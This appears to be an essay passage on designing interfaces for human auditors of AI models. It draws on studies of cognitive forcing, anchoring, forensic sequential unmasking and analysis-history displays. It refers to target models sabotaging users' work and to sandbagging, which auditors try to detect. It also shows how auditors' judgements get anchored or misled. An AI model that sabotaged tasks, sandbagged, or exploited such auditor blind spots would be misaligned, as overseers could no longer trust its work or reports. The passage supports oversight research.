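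Seeing both sides worked best for people who thought they might solve the problem with more time. People who could not solve it did slightly better with the full trace than with both sides. Among people who said they knew the answer, those who saw both sides were the least accurate, 18.5 points below those who saw no explanation. Some of them may have abandoned a correct judgement after reading the argument against it. But very few answers fell into this category (the 61.5% figure would match 8 correct judgements out of 13), so the gap could easily be due to chance. The possible effect is still worth testing with auditors, who can often check a claim against the transcript and may not need a second argument.

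Designers who relied on participants' ratings would have favoured a different explanation, the one-sided argument. Participants found it helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83.0% of the time, although a different model had written it, compared with 72.4% for arguments on both sides and 56.5% for the trace. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. However, they were right less often when they found it helpful, in 55.8% of cases compared with 66.7%.

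A transcript viewer could show, next to each passage flagged by a judge model, the strongest argument that the target was sabotaging its user's work and the strongest argument that it was following instructions, both linked to the relevant lines. A feature display could put passages that support a label next to passages that fit the label but did not activate the feature. Auditors would have about twice as much to read. A model told to argue both sides will also produce an argument for each when the evidence is one-sided. In Taylor and colleagues' game, the AI agent readily presented a harmless model's middling test score as a sign of sandbagging.

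### Judging before seeing the machine's verdict

Designers can also make people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This is a kind of "cognitive forcing", interrupting people at the moment of decision so that they think instead of following a hunch. It is meant to prevent anchoring. Anchoring may explain why the AuditBench agents that read Petri's summaries then questioned the target so little.

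The tool requires auditors to record a judgement after they read the transcript and before they see the machine's verdict. They can change their judgement, and the tool later shows the first one beside the machine's verdict for comparison. This early judgement is not a premature commitment, because the auditors already have the evidence and lack only the machine's opinion of it. Only this comparison depends on the first judgement, whereas an auditor who commits to the wrong scaffold has to run the tests again.

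In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an answer with an explanation, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion immediately. In three forcing designs, people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it.

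When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people made the same choice 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% with the ordinary designs to 27% with the forcing designs, but it was 49% among people working without AI.

Over all the meals, people's accuracy was almost the same, at 56% with the ordinary designs and 57% with forcing. Those averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to about 67%, so forcing seems to have made people reject some good advice along with the bad. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a short wait.

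Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The forcing designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. For meals the AI got wrong, this group's share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11%, while the rise from 3% to 6% among the others was not statistically significant.

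In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested how the timing of AI advice affects professionals' diagnoses. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs, checking each for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's opinion from the start, and eight had to record a provisional diagnosis first. When the AI flagged a finding, 71% of diagnoses in the first group and 65% in the second agreed with it.

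The researchers looked separately at findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, where the right answer is most certain. On these findings, judging first made radiologists more independent of the AI but did not make them more accurate overall. Those who judged first were slightly less accurate than the others when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and slightly more accurate when it was wrong (66% against 62%). Their overall accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for the others and 94% for the AI alone.

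Radiologists who judged first and those who didn't both averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a difference. Those who judged first found the AI less useful than the others did.

They also revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and only 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. A first judgement can evidently be hard to give up even when the software makes it easy to change, so the difference from premature commitment is smaller in practice than in principle.

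Later experiments with forcing have produced mixed results:

- In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people read a conversation and a reference document, then wrote a reply, which is closer to an auditor's reading than choosing ingredients. Those who had to draft a reply first used less of the AI's text, but drafting didn't give the protection that Buçinca and colleagues had found, and participants thought it took too much effort.
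- In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 lay participants planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate their choices. Warnings during the conversation cut the share of manipulative recommendations they followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, there was no detectable improvement over having no warning. With 30 people per group, the study could have missed a small benefit.
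- *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) on mental health emergencies, in which forcing failed to reduce the influence of a biased AI.
- *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second.

The plain warning in *AI Watchdog* changed what people did but did not make them significantly better at pointing out the manipulation. This is a drawback for auditing, because an auditor's job is to point out misbehaviour.

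*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested additions to a language model's advice, such as a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain passages, with 400 participants who answered logic and estimation questions. The additions reduced over-reliance but generally did not help people follow good advice and reject bad advice. In some contexts, people became more confident after wrongly relying on the advice. All participants answered the questions before they saw the advice, so the experiment did not test the effect of answering first.

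A recorded first judgement may be more useful for deciding when to bring in someone else. Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, people who disagreed with an AI adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The researchers calculated from the recorded judgements that having a second person, also working without the AI, settle each disagreement would have been 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

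The method would have required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The datasets covered tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and classifying reviews. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, but the method still improved results overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. In an audit, the first person and the judge model might overlook the same omission, and then nobody would consult a second person.

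A transcript viewer could hide the judge model's scores and highlights until the auditor has entered a verdict and a reason, then send cases where the auditor and the model disagree to a colleague. The viewer could still use the hidden scores to choose which of thousands of transcripts the auditor reads, and include some low-scoring ones so that being selected doesn't reveal a high score. In a feature display, the auditor could read the example passages and type a label before seeing the generated one. Both designs would slow the work down, so they are best suited to the cases most likely to decide the audit's overall verdict.

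### Releasing information in a fixed order

A judge model's score can influence an auditor's first reading, and so can knowing which company made the model being tested, how it did on other tests or which verdict the managers hope for.

Forensic scientists have studied this problem for years. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had already judged. They changed 17% of their judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. A review cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that showed an effect of confirmation bias.

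Even information that examiners need can mislead them if they see it too early. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An official inquiry pointed to circular reasoning, in which an examiner works backwards from the suspect's print to the one from the crime scene. According to *Biased and Biasing*, this is partly why the FBI's laboratory moved towards a fixed order of work.

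In linear sequential unmasking, an examiner studies the evidence from the crime scene and forms an opinion of it before seeing anything from the suspect. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version for other kinds of expert. A handwriting expert, for example, examines the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. The expert then receives other relevant information, starting with the least biasing and most objective items, and never receives irrelevant information.

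The experiments on confessions and alibis show that context changes experts' judgements, but they don't measure how many errors unmasking prevents. That would require comparing examiners who use it with examiners who don't.

Withholding information could also cause errors. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports a persistent objection that context makes forensic decisions more accurate. It responds by citing a mathematical analysis by William Thompson, in which irrelevant information can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person if it makes examiners more willing to declare a match. That is a good reason to withhold irrelevant information, but it doesn't establish which information is irrelevant.

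The same question would be hard to answer in an audit. An auditor cannot tell whether deleting a file was sabotage without knowing what the user asked for, so a transcript viewer should show the instructions and the conversation first. It could then show the judge model's assessment, followed by the target's name and its results on other tests. In Taylor and colleagues' game, a viewer that hid Yew's misleading size at first would have let the blue team describe Yew's clumsy mistakes before trying to explain them. The team would still have needed to know the size eventually, because a model's size is reasonable evidence of what it should be able to do.

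The natural order for a feature display is to show the passages first, then the generated label and its score. The closest evidence from a real display is still one expert in Kim and colleagues' study, who worked in the reverse order.

With a fixed order, somebody also has to decide what to hold back and set up each case. An auditor who helped to build the test already knows most of what would be held back.

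### Showing what nobody has examined

A display of the analysis history is meant to show users what they have not yet looked at. The software logs each item the user opens and each filter they set, then marks these on the screen. *Lumos* (2021), for instance, presents a tool that colours data points by how often the analyst has interacted with them, so that neglected data stands out.

*Utilizing Provenance as an Attribute for Visual Data Analysis* (2025) reports an exploratory study of a similar tool, ProvenanceLens, which let 16 users sort and chart data by how often and how recently they had looked at it. With the tool, they answered questions about their own analysis accurately and confidently. The answers sometimes surprised them, which suggests that people don't always remember what they have covered. The questions were about what users had looked at, so the study doesn't show whether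 the tool helps people draw the right conclusions from the data.

Showing people how others have used an interface may also help. *ProvenanceWidgets* (2024) cites an earlier experiment in which users made substantially more unique discoveries in the data when marks on sliders and buttons showed how others had used them. An auditor would also want to know how many of those discoveries were real.

A transcript viewer with this kind of history might show that the auditor had opened 40 of 2,100 transcripts and none of the 300 in which the target could delete files. An auditor about to write "no sign of sabotage" would see how little evidence supported the claim. In a feature display, the history could list the search terms the auditor had tried and the features they had looked up but never tested on new text. Marking settings still at their defaults would show where a specification curve was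 needed. The history could also reveal questions nobody had asked the target, which the auditor could then ask in bulk using a tool that writes varied prompts.

The history covers only what passes through the interface. Even if HAL's logs had shown that somebody had opened every Generalist episode, half of the episodes would still have been ungraded, and only a check of the grading code would have revealed that they were ungraded.

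Marks on the screen add clutter, and complete logs are hard to use. *ProvThreads* (2018) notes that such logs are often long and verbose, so people need summaries of them. A summary can leave out an important gap in what the auditor examined. Auditors might also start opening transcripts just to clear the marks. To discourage this, the transcript viewer could count a transcript as examined only after the auditor had recorded a judgement about it. If several auditors share the history, the viewer could show which transcripts colleagues have looked at but hide their judgements until each auditor has recorded their own.
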